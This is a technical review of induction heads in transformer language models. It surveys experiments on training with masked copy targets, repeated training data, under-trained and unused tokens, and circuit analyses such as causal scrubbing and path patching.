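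The result for texts without dependence between neighbouring tokens is less clear. At the highest repetition rates, Aoyama and colleagues' models had low prefix-matching scores but still promoted the right token and predicted repeated sequences well. The researchers have no explanation for this. The models may copy by a mechanism that the prefix-matching score does not detect.

### Masking the tokens that induction could predict

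Şahin and colleagues trained on natural text but left every token that completes a repeated pair out of the loss, while keeping it in the input. They named the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. In "She saw the cat. Later the cat slept", the loss excludes the second "cat" but includes the second "the", because "Later the" is a new pair. The method changes how the heads develop, whereas ablation removes heads from a finished model.

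The researchers trained models with one billion parameters on the Pile with the ordinary loss, with HAPAX, or with a stricter version of HAPAX called Thresholded-HAPAX. Thresholded-HAPAX also leaves out pairs that resemble an earlier pair, meaning that the embeddings of the corresponding tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.3. The test showed the models 25 random tokens twice and scored their prediction of the last token. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the Thresholded-HAPAX model's was 89% lower.

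The phrase "relative to the vanilla model" suggests that the drops are relative and not in percentage points. The difference is small because the ordinary model's accuracy is close to 100%. If its final accuracy was near the 93.7% it had reached by step 5,000, relative drops would leave HAPAX at about 32% and the stricter version at about 10%. Drops in percentage points would leave them at about 28% and 5%.

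HAPAX also learns from fewer tokens, so the researchers trained a control model that left out the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, the control had an accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 13.3% for HAPAX. The drop in copying therefore comes from which tokens HAPAX leaves out rather than how many.

HAPAX differs from training on text without repetition because it trains the model not to copy. Among the tokens that still count towards the loss, the correct answer is never one that has followed the current token earlier in the context, so copying can only raise the probability of wrong answers. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the reliability of repetition is exactly zero for these tokens. Şahin and colleagues report two results that support this reading. Accuracy on repeated natural text fell during training, and six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered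 the probability of the right token, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. The experiment shows that heads respond strongly to whether copying is rewarded, but a model trained on text that never repeats may learn to copy more than the HAPAX results suggest.

Matching also fell sharply, but less than copying did. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Some matching may develop without any reward for copying, because models have other uses for previous-token heads, such as joining the fragments of a word. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.122, but the three heads that then scored highest were also among the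 top matching heads at the end of ordinary training. A head's random starting weights can therefore bias it towards matching before training.

Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction while training on data that still rewarded copying. When they penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. In a smaller model, they reset every head whose score passed 0.3, and the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training kept producing copying despite both interventions, which is good evidence that the reward matters more than any particular head.

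### What happened to tasks that need more than copying

If induction heads were the basis of most in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues hypothesised, the HAPAX models should have lost more than the ability to copy. Şahin and colleagues tested them on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of repeating one, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Each prompt contained five worked examples.

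Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can succeed partly by copying. The researchers therefore also ran the tasks with examples that never contained the right answer.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Examples may contain the right answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples never contain it | 15.1% | 22.1% |

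Among tasks with a significant difference, HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on 26 of 28 when the examples excluded the right answer, and on 13 of 22 when they did not. Part of its advantage comes from the ordinary model's tendency to copy answers from the examples, which is always a mistake when the right answer is excluded. This is clearest in sentence-level tasks, where the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% once the examples no longer contained the answer, while HAPAX's rose from 9.4% to 18.1%.

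The stricter version did worse than HAPAX, probably because it leaves out more than half of all tokens, including many from which the model could learn something other than copying. It still beat the ordinary model on 16 of 26 tasks when the examples excluded the answer. On tasks that require taking the answer from the prompt, HAPAX and the stricter version both did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the tasks with a significant difference.

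The main results come from a single training run for each method, although a comparison of larger models showed similar trends. None of these models is good at the tasks, with accuracy of around 20%. The ability to learn such tasks from examples still appeared at about the same point in training with and without HAPAX, so it does not seem to depend on the sudden formation of strong induction heads.

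### Repeating whole documents

Repetition can have the opposite effect when whole documents recur in the training data. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text appeared once, and the rest was a small sample repeated many times.

Repetition did the most harm at intermediate levels, while a few repeats, or very many repeats of a tiny sample, did little. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model's loss on new text rose to nearly that of a 340-million-parameter model, even though 90% of its training text was unique. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a sample of intermediate size is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

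Repeated data harmed copying more than general performance. The researchers tested copying by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. They expressed the damage as a reduction in effective size, by finding how small a normally trained model would have to be to do equally badly. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, models copied as badly as normally trained models a third of their size. On new text, effective size fell by at most about 15%. In the worst cases, further copies of the paragraph did not improve the model's predictions at all.

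Prefix matching also deteriorated. With 3% repeated data, effective size on this score fell by an average of 32%, though the same paper elsewhere describes the drop as a halving. At higher proportions of repeated data, copying still suffered more than general performance, but prefix matching no longer did. The evidence of damage to induction heads specifically is therefore weaker than the evidence of damage to copying.

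When a phrase repeats within the context, the model can look up the earlier occurrence. Because the repeated phrases differ from one document to the next, a general copying rule works better than memorising each one. When a whole document repeats thousands of updates later, the earlier copy is no longer in the context, so the model can predict the document better only if it has stored it in its parameters. Once it has, it can also predict the phrases repeated inside that document from memory, and they no longer train it to copy. Musat and colleagues found a similar conflict in their two-layer model, where memorised pairs slowed the formation of the induction head.

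Less practice in copying cannot explain all the damage, however. When 3% of the training data is repeated, the other 97% still contains the usual repetition within each context, so the model gets almost as much practice as before. Competition for the model's capacity, which Hernandez and colleagues propose, is a more plausible cause of a threefold reduction.

Repeating training data does not always harm in-context abilities. Şahin and colleagues report that Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition in the training data makes new abilities emerge sooner. This can be consistent with the damage from repeated documents, because an ability could appear earlier and still be weaker after 100 billion tokens. The harm also depends heavily on the size of the repeated sample and the number of repeats, so moderate repetition could speed up learning without using much of the model's capacity.

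## Random, rare and untrained tokens in pretrained language models

Developers don't usually hold tokens back to test how induction generalises, but researchers can still test pretrained models on all three kinds of unseen input. They can put familiar tokens in a random order, search the vocabulary for undertrained tokens, or use spare tokens that developers reserve for later. Pretrained models do very well on random orders and fail on some rare tokens, but it is much harder to tell whether their induction heads cause the failures.

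### Familiar tokens in a random order

Pretrained models learn early in training to continue repeated random tokens. The ordinary model in the HAPAX experiments reached 93.7% accuracy at this within 5,000 steps.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt listed random tokens and then started the same list again. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7B failed at this task but could still copy a list of English words, because other heads copy whole words by their meaning. These other heads help much less with arbitrary tokens. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, while the result for Pythia-6.9B was less clear.

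Accuracy on repeated random tokens measures the combined effect of many heads, not only induction heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The two induction heads in that circuit are also among the 20 heads, out of 144, that contribute most to continuing repeated random tokens. Most of the heads that move the name to the output contribute too, though some of them make the right token less likely.

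The tests also use well-trained tokens, often by design. Olsson and colleagues leave out the least common tokens, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) drops the 4% most frequent and the 4% least frequent. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* uses only the 100 most common English tokens, each with a leading space. Feucht and colleagues shuffle the tokens of a document from the Pile, explicitly to avoid under-trained ones.

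These choices keep a few bad vectors from distorting a head's score, but they leave rare tokens untested. Shuffling a document also means that a common token like "the" can appear several times in the first list, each time followed by a different token, so matching on one token no longer gives a single answer.

### Matches that are similar but not identical

Olsson and colleagues also examined whether induction heads respond to text that resembles an earlier passage without repeating it. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, they picked three heads that pass the tests on random tokens and observed them on more structured text.

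| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | Behaviour on structured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences from *Harry Potter* |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | When a sentence appears in several languages, attends to the earlier word whose meaning comes next |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier examples of the same category |

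In the text for the pattern-matching head, each line combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination. "April frog" and "July lion" both get 0, while "purple frog" gets 2. At the colon before the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the earlier numbers. The head often did not attend to lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to another category.

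The translation head is a less straightforward case of induction because it attends to the right word in the other language but does not always directly raise the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further, which would fit its low copying score.

They call these examples anecdotal, and three selected heads cannot show how common the behaviour is. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a weaker form of it in much smaller models, two-layer transformers whose induction heads copied tokens with "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens".

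Inexact matching extends the rule beyond literal repetition, but it makes the head more dependent on training. The model has to learn that "largest" and the German "größte" are related, because nothing in the tokens themselves connects them. It cannot have learned such a relation for a token that was absent from its training data.

If an induction head does both literal copying and abstract matching, whether it can still handle an untrained token literally depends on how it combines the two. Olsson and colleagues suggest two explanations. The head may use one general algorithm for analogies, with literal copying as a special case, just as one could describe copying an English sentence as translating it from English into English. If this algorithm compares only meanings, an untrained token gives it little to compare. Alternatively, the head may copy literally when it works directly from the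 embeddings and match abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. It could then still match an untrained token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, as long as the token's embedding is distinguishable from the others.

### Tokens that training neglected

In posts on the forum LessWrong in 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to badly trained tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd", which produced strange and inaccurate output in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) recount in *GlitchProber* that later work found the behaviour to be unstable, with small changes to the prompt making a large difference. This suggests that a failure does not depend only on the token.

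Land and Bartolo made the search for under-trained tokens systematic by starting from the model's weights. A token may be under-trained if its embedding has an unusually small norm or its unembedding is close to those of tokens known to be unused. In OLMo, these signs correlate with how often each token occurred in training.

They then apply their 1% test to the most suspicious tokens, using three repetitive prompts that suit base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

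In Llama-2 7B, they tested the 639 tokens that looked most undertrained, about 2% of the vocabulary, and confirmed 20 as undertrained. The model therefore passed the test on the other 97%. The test is lenient, however, because a token needs a probability of only 1% to pass. That is far above the 0.003% each token would get if all 32,000 were equally likely, but far below confident copying. Plotting the probability of a correct repetition against a token's training count would show whether copying declines gradually with rarity or fails only for the rarest tokens.

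Zhang and colleagues found far more failures in the chat version of the same model. They asked it, "Can you repeat the token '{token}' and return it back to me?", for each of the 32,000 tokens, with randomness switched off. It failed to return the exact token for 6,425 of them, or 20%.

Rarity cannot easily explain so many failures. Even if all 639 tokens that Land and Bartolo tested were among the failures, the other 5,786, or 90%, would involve tokens outside the most suspicious 2%. The two studies used different versions of the model, different prompts and different criteria, any of which could affect the results. The chat model may answer the request in an unexpected way, and it has to rank the token first rather than just give it a probability of 1%. Pasting the token into a sentence can also change how the tokenizer splits the text, so that the model never receives the intended token.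 A token that stands for one byte of a longer character cannot be pasted in as readable text.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the chat model's attention weights for the 6,425 failing tokens with those for an equal number of normal tokens. The distributions differed in some heads, most of all in later layers, from roughly layer 19 to layer 31. The contrast was particularly clear in Qwen-7B-Chat, where weights were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for failing ones.

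The comparison does not establish that matching is broken, because it does not single out induction heads or show which position received the attention. A weight near 1 could come from a head that found a perfect match, or from one that failed to find one and attended to the first token of the text instead, as Elhage and colleagues observed in induction heads.

Their attempt to repair the failures is more informative. They moved the feed-forward activations closer to the range for normal tokens without changing the weights. Across five open models, this restored correct behaviour for an average of about 50% of the failing tokens. For these tokens, the unembedding cannot have made the right output impossible, and the model must have retained enough information about the token to recover it. But the test covers all the tokens that failed the chat-style request, many of which may have had good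 vectors.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, can affect the embeddings of rare tokens. Lazić and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 models. After tuning, the embedding matrix was more strongly concentrated in its two main directions, especially in the smallest model. Many of the tokens that had moved closer together were HTML tags or symbols from non-Latin scripts. For example, the cosine similarity between a closing heading tag and a piece of HTML punctuation rose from −0.044 to 0.273.

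These tokens may be common in the pretraining text but rare in the tuning data. Lazić and colleagues could not check this, and they doubt that the change does much harm. If they are right about the cause, though, a token's frequency in pretraining does not fully measure how well trained it is in the finished model.

### The unused tokens in Gemma 3

Gemma 3 provides a cleaner test of untrained tokens because Google left 99 of the 262,144 tokens in its vocabulary unused, for developers to assign later. The models have tied embeddings. Lazić and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of these 99 tokens, and between the vectors of 100 randomly chosen tokens that the models use. The table gives the average for each group.

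| Model | Dimensions | Unused, base model | Unused, after instruction tuning | Used, base model | Used, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are much more similar to each other than the used ones are in every model, in line with the contraction lemma and the results from small models. Instruction tuning did not cause this, since the base models have the same or higher similarities.

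The effect is also much weaker in the larger models. The five-token example in the section on the hand-built circuit gives a rough idea of how this affects matching. A cosine of 0.78 between all tokens reduced the attention on the right position from 0.97 to 0.50. With the same matching strength, a cosine of 0.33 would leave it at 0.90, and a cosine of 0.24 at 0.93. Similarity alone would therefore do little damage to matching in the three larger models, at least in short prompts. However, some pairs can be nearly identical even when the average cosine is low, and a real head compares projections of the vectors, which could be more or less similar than the vectors themselves.

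To see whether the similarity matters in practice, Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned 1B model on their logic problems. They used 80 single-token symbols, which were either unused tokens, English adjectives, or single and doubled letters. The model reached about 90% accuracy on new problems in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. At 128 problems per step, that is fewer than 64,000 problems compared with about 640,000.

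This tenfold difference shows that untrained tokens are a poor starting point, but doesn't explain why. Lazić and colleagues suggest that the similarity of the vectors may be the cause. Other possible causes are that the unused tokens start with very low logits and that the model has never been trained on text containing them. Letters also have an advantage because they often serve as variable names in ordinary text. Giving the 80 unused tokens fresh random vectors before fine-tuning would remove the similarity, but the model would still have had no training on them. If learning then took about 500 steps, the similarity or the low logits would be responsible. If it still took thousands, the lack of training would be a better explanation.

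The experiment also doesn't measure induction on untrained tokens, because the test problems use the same 80 symbols as the fine-tuning, and by the end the model has trained on them thoroughly. It used only the 1B model, in which the unused tokens are most alike, so the delay could be much shorter in the larger models.

### Tracing a failed repetition to its cause

Induction heads may work even when a model cannot repeat a token, because the token's very low logit can hide their contribution. Suppose training has reduced an unused token's probability to one in 100 million. A head that raises the token's logit by 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, but its probability is still only about 0.02%. The token would fail Land and Bartolo's test even though the head had identified it and greatly increased its probability.

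The tests also depend more on copying than on matching. In Zhang and colleagues' request, the unfamiliar token is in quotation marks. If the model also opens its answer with a quotation mark, an induction head can match that very common token and copy what followed it. The unfamiliar token is then the one copied (B) and never has to be the one matched (A), so a failure would not show that the head cannot recognise the token when it reappears.

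Producing unseen symbols and telling them apart are easier to separate as problems in the small models that Lazić and colleagues trained from scratch. Copy attention let some of these models handle one unseen symbol but not a whole problem of unseen symbols, which suggests that the two difficulties are distinct. The high similarity in Gemma 3 1B makes it plausible that both occur there too. In the larger models, producing the token seems more likely to be the main obstacle.

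One could separate the causes in a pretrained model by using an untrained token as either A or B, but not both, and recording the head's attention and its effect on the logits as well as the final answer. The table shows what each fault would produce in a head that works normally on familiar tokens.

| Fault | Untrained A, familiar B | Familiar A, untrained B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The head misses B's position | Normal |
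| Copying | Normal | The head attends to B but does not raise its logit |
| Unembedding gives the token a very low logit | Normal | The head raises B's logit, but its probability stays low |
| Unembeddings of untrained tokens are nearly identical | Normal | The head raises the logits of all untrained tokens together |

The syllogism test in *Dual Process Learning* is similar to the first of these prompts, but in that test correct matching favours the wrong answer. A plain repeated sequence would avoid this. Running it on both the base and chat versions of a model would also show how much of the difference between 20 failures and 6,425 comes from instruction tuning and how much comes from the wording of the request.

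## How learned induction circuits differ from the two-head design

Whether an induction head works on an unfamiliar token depends on how the trained circuit finds the earlier match and what it copies from there. Trained circuits do roughly the same job as the hand-built two-head design, but they use more heads and more context, and treat individual tokens less uniformly. The closest comparisons come from two-layer models without feed-forward layers, which are simple enough for researchers to trace every path from input to output.

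### Testing for copying and matching with eigenvalues

Multiplying a head's weights together gives a table of how attending to each token affects every logit. Let $W_E$ hold the embeddings and $W_U$ the unembeddings. The table for copying is then

$$M = W_U\,W_O W_V\,W_E$$

The entry of the matrix $M$ in row $v$ and column $t$ is the amount that full attention to token $t$ adds to the logit of token $v$. In the ideal circuit, $M$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, so full attention to any token raises that token's logit by the same amount and changes no other logit.

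The table $M$ has an entry for every pair of tokens, which is too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, an eigenvector might contrast plural words with singular ones, so each group promotes its own members. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common, so a large majority of positive ones is good evidence of copying.

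The researchers applied the same test to matching, using the table that compares the current token with the token the previous-token head has copied forward:

$$C = W_E^{T}\,W_Q^{T} W_K\,W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\,W_E$$

All the induction heads in the two-layer model were close to the positive extreme on both tests. These heads first stood out for their strong connection to the previous-token head, but a strong connection could also have had negative eigenvalues, so the result is evidence that the heads match tokens.

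It is weaker evidence about any particular token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's logit by 3.

Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that the average diagonal entry of the matrix is positive. This is because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is a token's effect on its own logit. If a head copied 49,500 tokens equally well and had no effect on the logits of the other 500, this sum would be only 1% lower than for a head that copied all 50,000 equally well. The average score on repeated random tokens is also insensitive to failures on a small share of tokens.

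Elhage and colleagues also suggest looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. They consider none of these measures a complete definition of copying. But measures that give a result for each token are better suited to studying unfamiliar tokens, because one could sort the results by how often each token appeared in training.

### A correction to the original circuit

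To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a first-layer head's output each second-layer head reads. For keys, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^{T}W_K\,W_O^{\text{first}}W_V^{\text{first}}\rVert}{\lVert W_Q^{T}W_K\rVert\;\lVert W_O^{\text{first}}W_V^{\text{first}}\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the version they first published, the only significant connections ran from a single previous-token head to the induction heads.

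That result came partly from a software bug. To save computation, the code multiplied the matrices in a different order, which leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the size of the product. The faulty score responded strongly to the connection that the two-head design requires and filtered out most others. After the correction, two of the induction heads also turned out to read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

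The main connection remained after the correction, but the circuit no longer consisted of just one previous-token head and the induction heads. The score shows only that the weights are aligned. A head might strongly read a signal that makes little difference to its predictions, so measuring each connection's importance requires changing the activations while the model runs.

Designs other than the two-head one are also possible. In models that store each token's position in the residual stream, a head could find the earlier A and pass on its position, so that a later head attends to the next position. Elhage and colleagues mention this alternative, but their own model could not use it because it kept position information out of the residual stream.

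### Replacing everything that should be irrelevant

Causal scrubbing, a method developed at Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. The researcher runs the computational paths that the hypothesis requires on the original text, and gives all other paths activations from a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should be about as good as before. The replacement activations are more realistic than zeros because they come from real text.

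The Redwood researchers applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the loss only where the current token was one after which induction generally predicts better than word-pair statistics do. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when both induction heads ran on a different text. For a hypothesis that gives a loss of $L$, the share of the loss recovered is

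$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The researchers began with the two-head design. Under this hypothesis, the induction head's query depends only on the current token's embedding, its key only on what the previous-token head has copied, and its value only on the embedding of the attended token. The table shows how much of the loss this hypothesis and its successors recovered. The query, key and value columns give the result when the researchers restricted only that input.

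| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head design | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Same tokens, but through all the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Heads that look for repeats treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
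| Previous-token head given a list of exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest improvement came from letting the same information travel through more heads. Many first-layer heads put much of their attention on the current position and add a transformed copy of the current token's embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads had apparently adapted to read the sum of the embedding and these copies. Other heads sometimes attended to the previous token as well and added to the key in the same way.

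Extending the query and key to the last three tokens raised the total from 62% to 76%. One explanation is that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one. The wider window also lets the key depend on B, the token being copied, so another explanation is that the heads favour certain tokens as B. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but only the second would make the heads' behaviour depend on what they learned about individual tokens.

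Three of the four unrestricted heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. At the token "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to every "Democratic" so far. Their attention therefore differs from text to text, but their output is almost the same as if they had attended only to the current token. When the researchers replaced their attention with attention to the current token alone, the query still recovered 97%.

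The fourth difference is that the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, "ve" attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", on full stops and on the word "to". Adding a short list of such exceptions recovered another 3% of the loss. Unlike the hand-built head, the trained one attends partly by token, so an unfamiliar token could in principle disrupt it and make the match fail before the induction head is involved.

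### What a recovery of 35% means

The Redwood researchers concluded that the simple hypothesis was quite wrong for these heads. The number was not controversial, since some of the researchers who had introduced induction heads guessed roughly the right values in advance. *Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the result means that the two-head design is mostly right but lacks details, or that it describes only a small part of what the heads do. According to the post, the design is still probably the best description limited to a single path for each of the query, key and value.

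The percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not the share of a head's behaviour that follows the hypothesis. It also compounds errors, so the total looks worse than any single part. In every row of the table, the figure for all three inputs is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the two-head design, that product is $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$.

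Replacing a path also adds misleading information in place of what it removes. If the query consists of the current token's embedding plus several transformed copies of it, testing the two-head hypothesis replaces the copies with ones from another text, so part of the query matches the wrong token. A hypothesis can therefore lose much of its score by omitting a redundant path, even if that path only helps match the same token.

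The two-head design failed to recover 65 percentage points. The researchers recovered 27 of these by adding paths that brought no new token into the match, so those points concern how the information travels rather than what the heads compute. Widening the window recovered another 14 points, some of which may reflect longer matching. The results therefore fit a head that mostly does induction by a more complicated route, although the number of points credited to each addition depends on the order in which the researchers added the paths.

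The Redwood researchers report that their hypotheses recovered less of the loss when they measured it on all tokens, including those after which induction rarely helps. This could mean that the heads do other things in ordinary text.

### Path patching and a head that repeats likely words

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), also at Redwood Research, investigated this possibility in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, using what appears to be the same two-layer model. Path patching is a simpler form of causal scrubbing in which the important paths receive one text and all the others receive a second. It extends activation patching from whole components to individual paths between them.

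The researchers measured the absolute change in loss at every token and then took the average. An increase on one token therefore could not cancel a decrease on another, as it can when one compares average losses. They expressed the result as

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the important paths intact}}{\text{average change with the induction heads' paths replaced}}$$

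On ordinary web text, the two-head design explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding the other first-layer heads at the same positions raised this to 48.6%, and extending the query and key to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. The improvements came in the same order as in the causal scrubbing experiments, but more of the effect remained unexplained.

To find the rest, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens on which the restricted model did worse than the original. Many were names such as "Batiste" that had appeared earlier in the text. They propose that one of the two induction heads also attends to earlier tokens that were likely to repeat in the training text, whatever the current token is, a behaviour they call parroting. The head then copies the attended token as usual. Its attention patterns support this, since it attended to words like "Brazil" from many different positions.

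Adding the paths that parroting needs raised the proportion explained to 73.5%. This is good evidence that the head uses information about the token it is about to copy. It is weaker evidence for parroting specifically, because the same paths would also let the head do induction more strongly for some Bs than for others.

Comparing two kinds of token helps separate induction from other behaviour. With the three-token window but without the parroting paths, the hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect when the current token was one that induction generally helps with, but only about 46% on less common tokens that had already occurred in the text. The paper's full-dataset baseline for this comparison differs from its earlier one without explanation, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact values. The 76% figure matches the corresponding causal scrubbing result on the same kind of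 token, although the two methods measure damage differently.

Parroting is the clearest case so far of an induction head that depends on repeated-token statistics. The model must have learned during training that "Brazil" tends to recur once a text has mentioned it. It cannot have learned this about an untrained token, and it has few examples to learn it from for a rare one. If the head predicts familiar names partly by parroting, its accuracy on them will overstate how well it would do on new tokens, where only the matching rule can help.

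A high percentage also does not show that the researchers have found the whole circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the problem to a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority reproduces the result, so the test would not reveal the remaining voters. They also stress that their results apply only to the distribution of text they tested. Paths that made no difference on that text could matter on tokens outside the distribution.

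### Matching more than one token

Induction heads need the wider window when several different tokens have followed the same token. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests this in another two-layer attention-only model with prompts such as A X B … C X D … A X. Both B and D have followed X, but only B has followed A X. The model gave B an average probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%.

The post then put more shared tokens between the distinguishing token and the one to predict. B's logit advantage over D shrank as the patterns became longer.

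| Length of the repeated pattern | Advantage of B over D |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 6.13 |
| 3 tokens | 2.65 |
| 4 tokens | 1.37 |
| 5 tokens | 0.32 |
| 6 tokens | −0.14 |

The limit fits the reach of a first-layer head that attends to the previous four or five tokens, most strongly to the token two places back. Activation patching supported this explanation. At a length of three, both this averaging head and the previous-token head were important, but at lengths of four and five, the averaging head mattered most.

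An average over recent tokens may lose their order and confuse "X Y" with "Y X", whereas the hand-built circuit keeps the order by using a separate head for each distance. In one test with reordered tokens, the model behaved as if order mattered little, but the post describes this result as inconclusive.

A wider window could help when A is unfamiliar but the tokens before it are well known, because that context can support the match even if the model represents A badly. But it could hurt if several unfamiliar tokens occur in a row, since the average may contain little that the induction head can use.

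### A shared subspace for matching

Larger models have many previous-token and induction heads, often several layers apart. For them to work together, the earlier heads must write information where the later ones read it. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied how this alignment develops and found that many heads share it.

The first model had two layers, with one head per layer, and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice, surrounded by other random tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others in training. In the test sequences, all tokens were equally likely and the repeated segments were 25 tokens long.

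For about 2,000 steps, the model learned only which tokens were common. Then its errors fell abruptly on both kinds of sequence. At the same time, the product of the first head's value-output matrix and the second head's query-key matrix developed a strong diagonal, consistent with a multiple of the identity plus noise. Muşat and colleagues proved a similar result for freshly drawn vectors, but this model used a fixed vocabulary and ordinary training.

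The researchers also compared the ten main directions in which the first head writes with the ten in which the second head reads. These two subspaces became closely aligned during the same transition. The main score uses only the best-aligned pair of directions, so it would be high even by chance, at roughly 0.7 for two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space. An average over all ten directions, which would be only 0.4 by chance, rose similarly, so the alignment seems to be real.

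When the repeated training segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the segments instead. The model therefore needed both repetition within each sequence and segments varied enough that memorising them was no easier than learning the rule.

Song and colleagues then looked for the same alignment in GPT-2 and several larger open models. They propose that previous-token heads write into one common subspace, which they call a bridge, and that induction heads read from it. They tested this by editing the weights and measuring how well the models continued repeated random tokens.

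In one experiment, swapping the query-key matrices among the induction heads changed the models' predictions only mildly, whereas replacing them with matrices from unrelated heads did much more damage. Swapping the value-output matrices among the previous-token heads gave a similar result. The heads within each group are therefore roughly interchangeable, as expected if they all use the same subspace.

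In the other experiment, they estimated the subspace from the induction heads' query-key matrices and collected its main directions as the columns of a matrix $V$. It had 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a twentieth of the dimensions in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all the attention heads in one of two ways:

$$\text{keep: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}VV^{T}, \qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - VV^{T})$$

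where $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. With the "keep" edit, the heads could compare the current token only with what earlier positions held inside the subspace, and accuracy fell slightly. With the "remove" edit, they could use everything except the subspace, and accuracy fell heavily. Together, the two edits are strong evidence that a small part of the residual stream carries most of the information that matching needs.

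Whether the induction heads can match an unfamiliar token therefore depends on how much of its embedding the previous-token heads carry into this subspace. If they carry none of it, the induction heads cannot match the token, even if its embedding is distinctive outside the subspace. Having many induction heads would not help much, because they share the subspace and would all fail on the same token.

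A random vector would probably still match itself, but more weakly than a familiar embedding does. On average, 6.5% of its squared length lies in any given 50 of 768 dimensions. Suppose, for illustration, that half the squared length of a familiar embedding lies in the directions that reach the bridge. A random vector of the same length would match itself about an eighth as strongly as the familiar embedding does. In the earlier five-token example, the attention on the right position would fall from 0.97 to about a third. The random vector would still match itself about seven times as strongly as it typically matches another random vector, so sharper attention could restore the attention on the right position.

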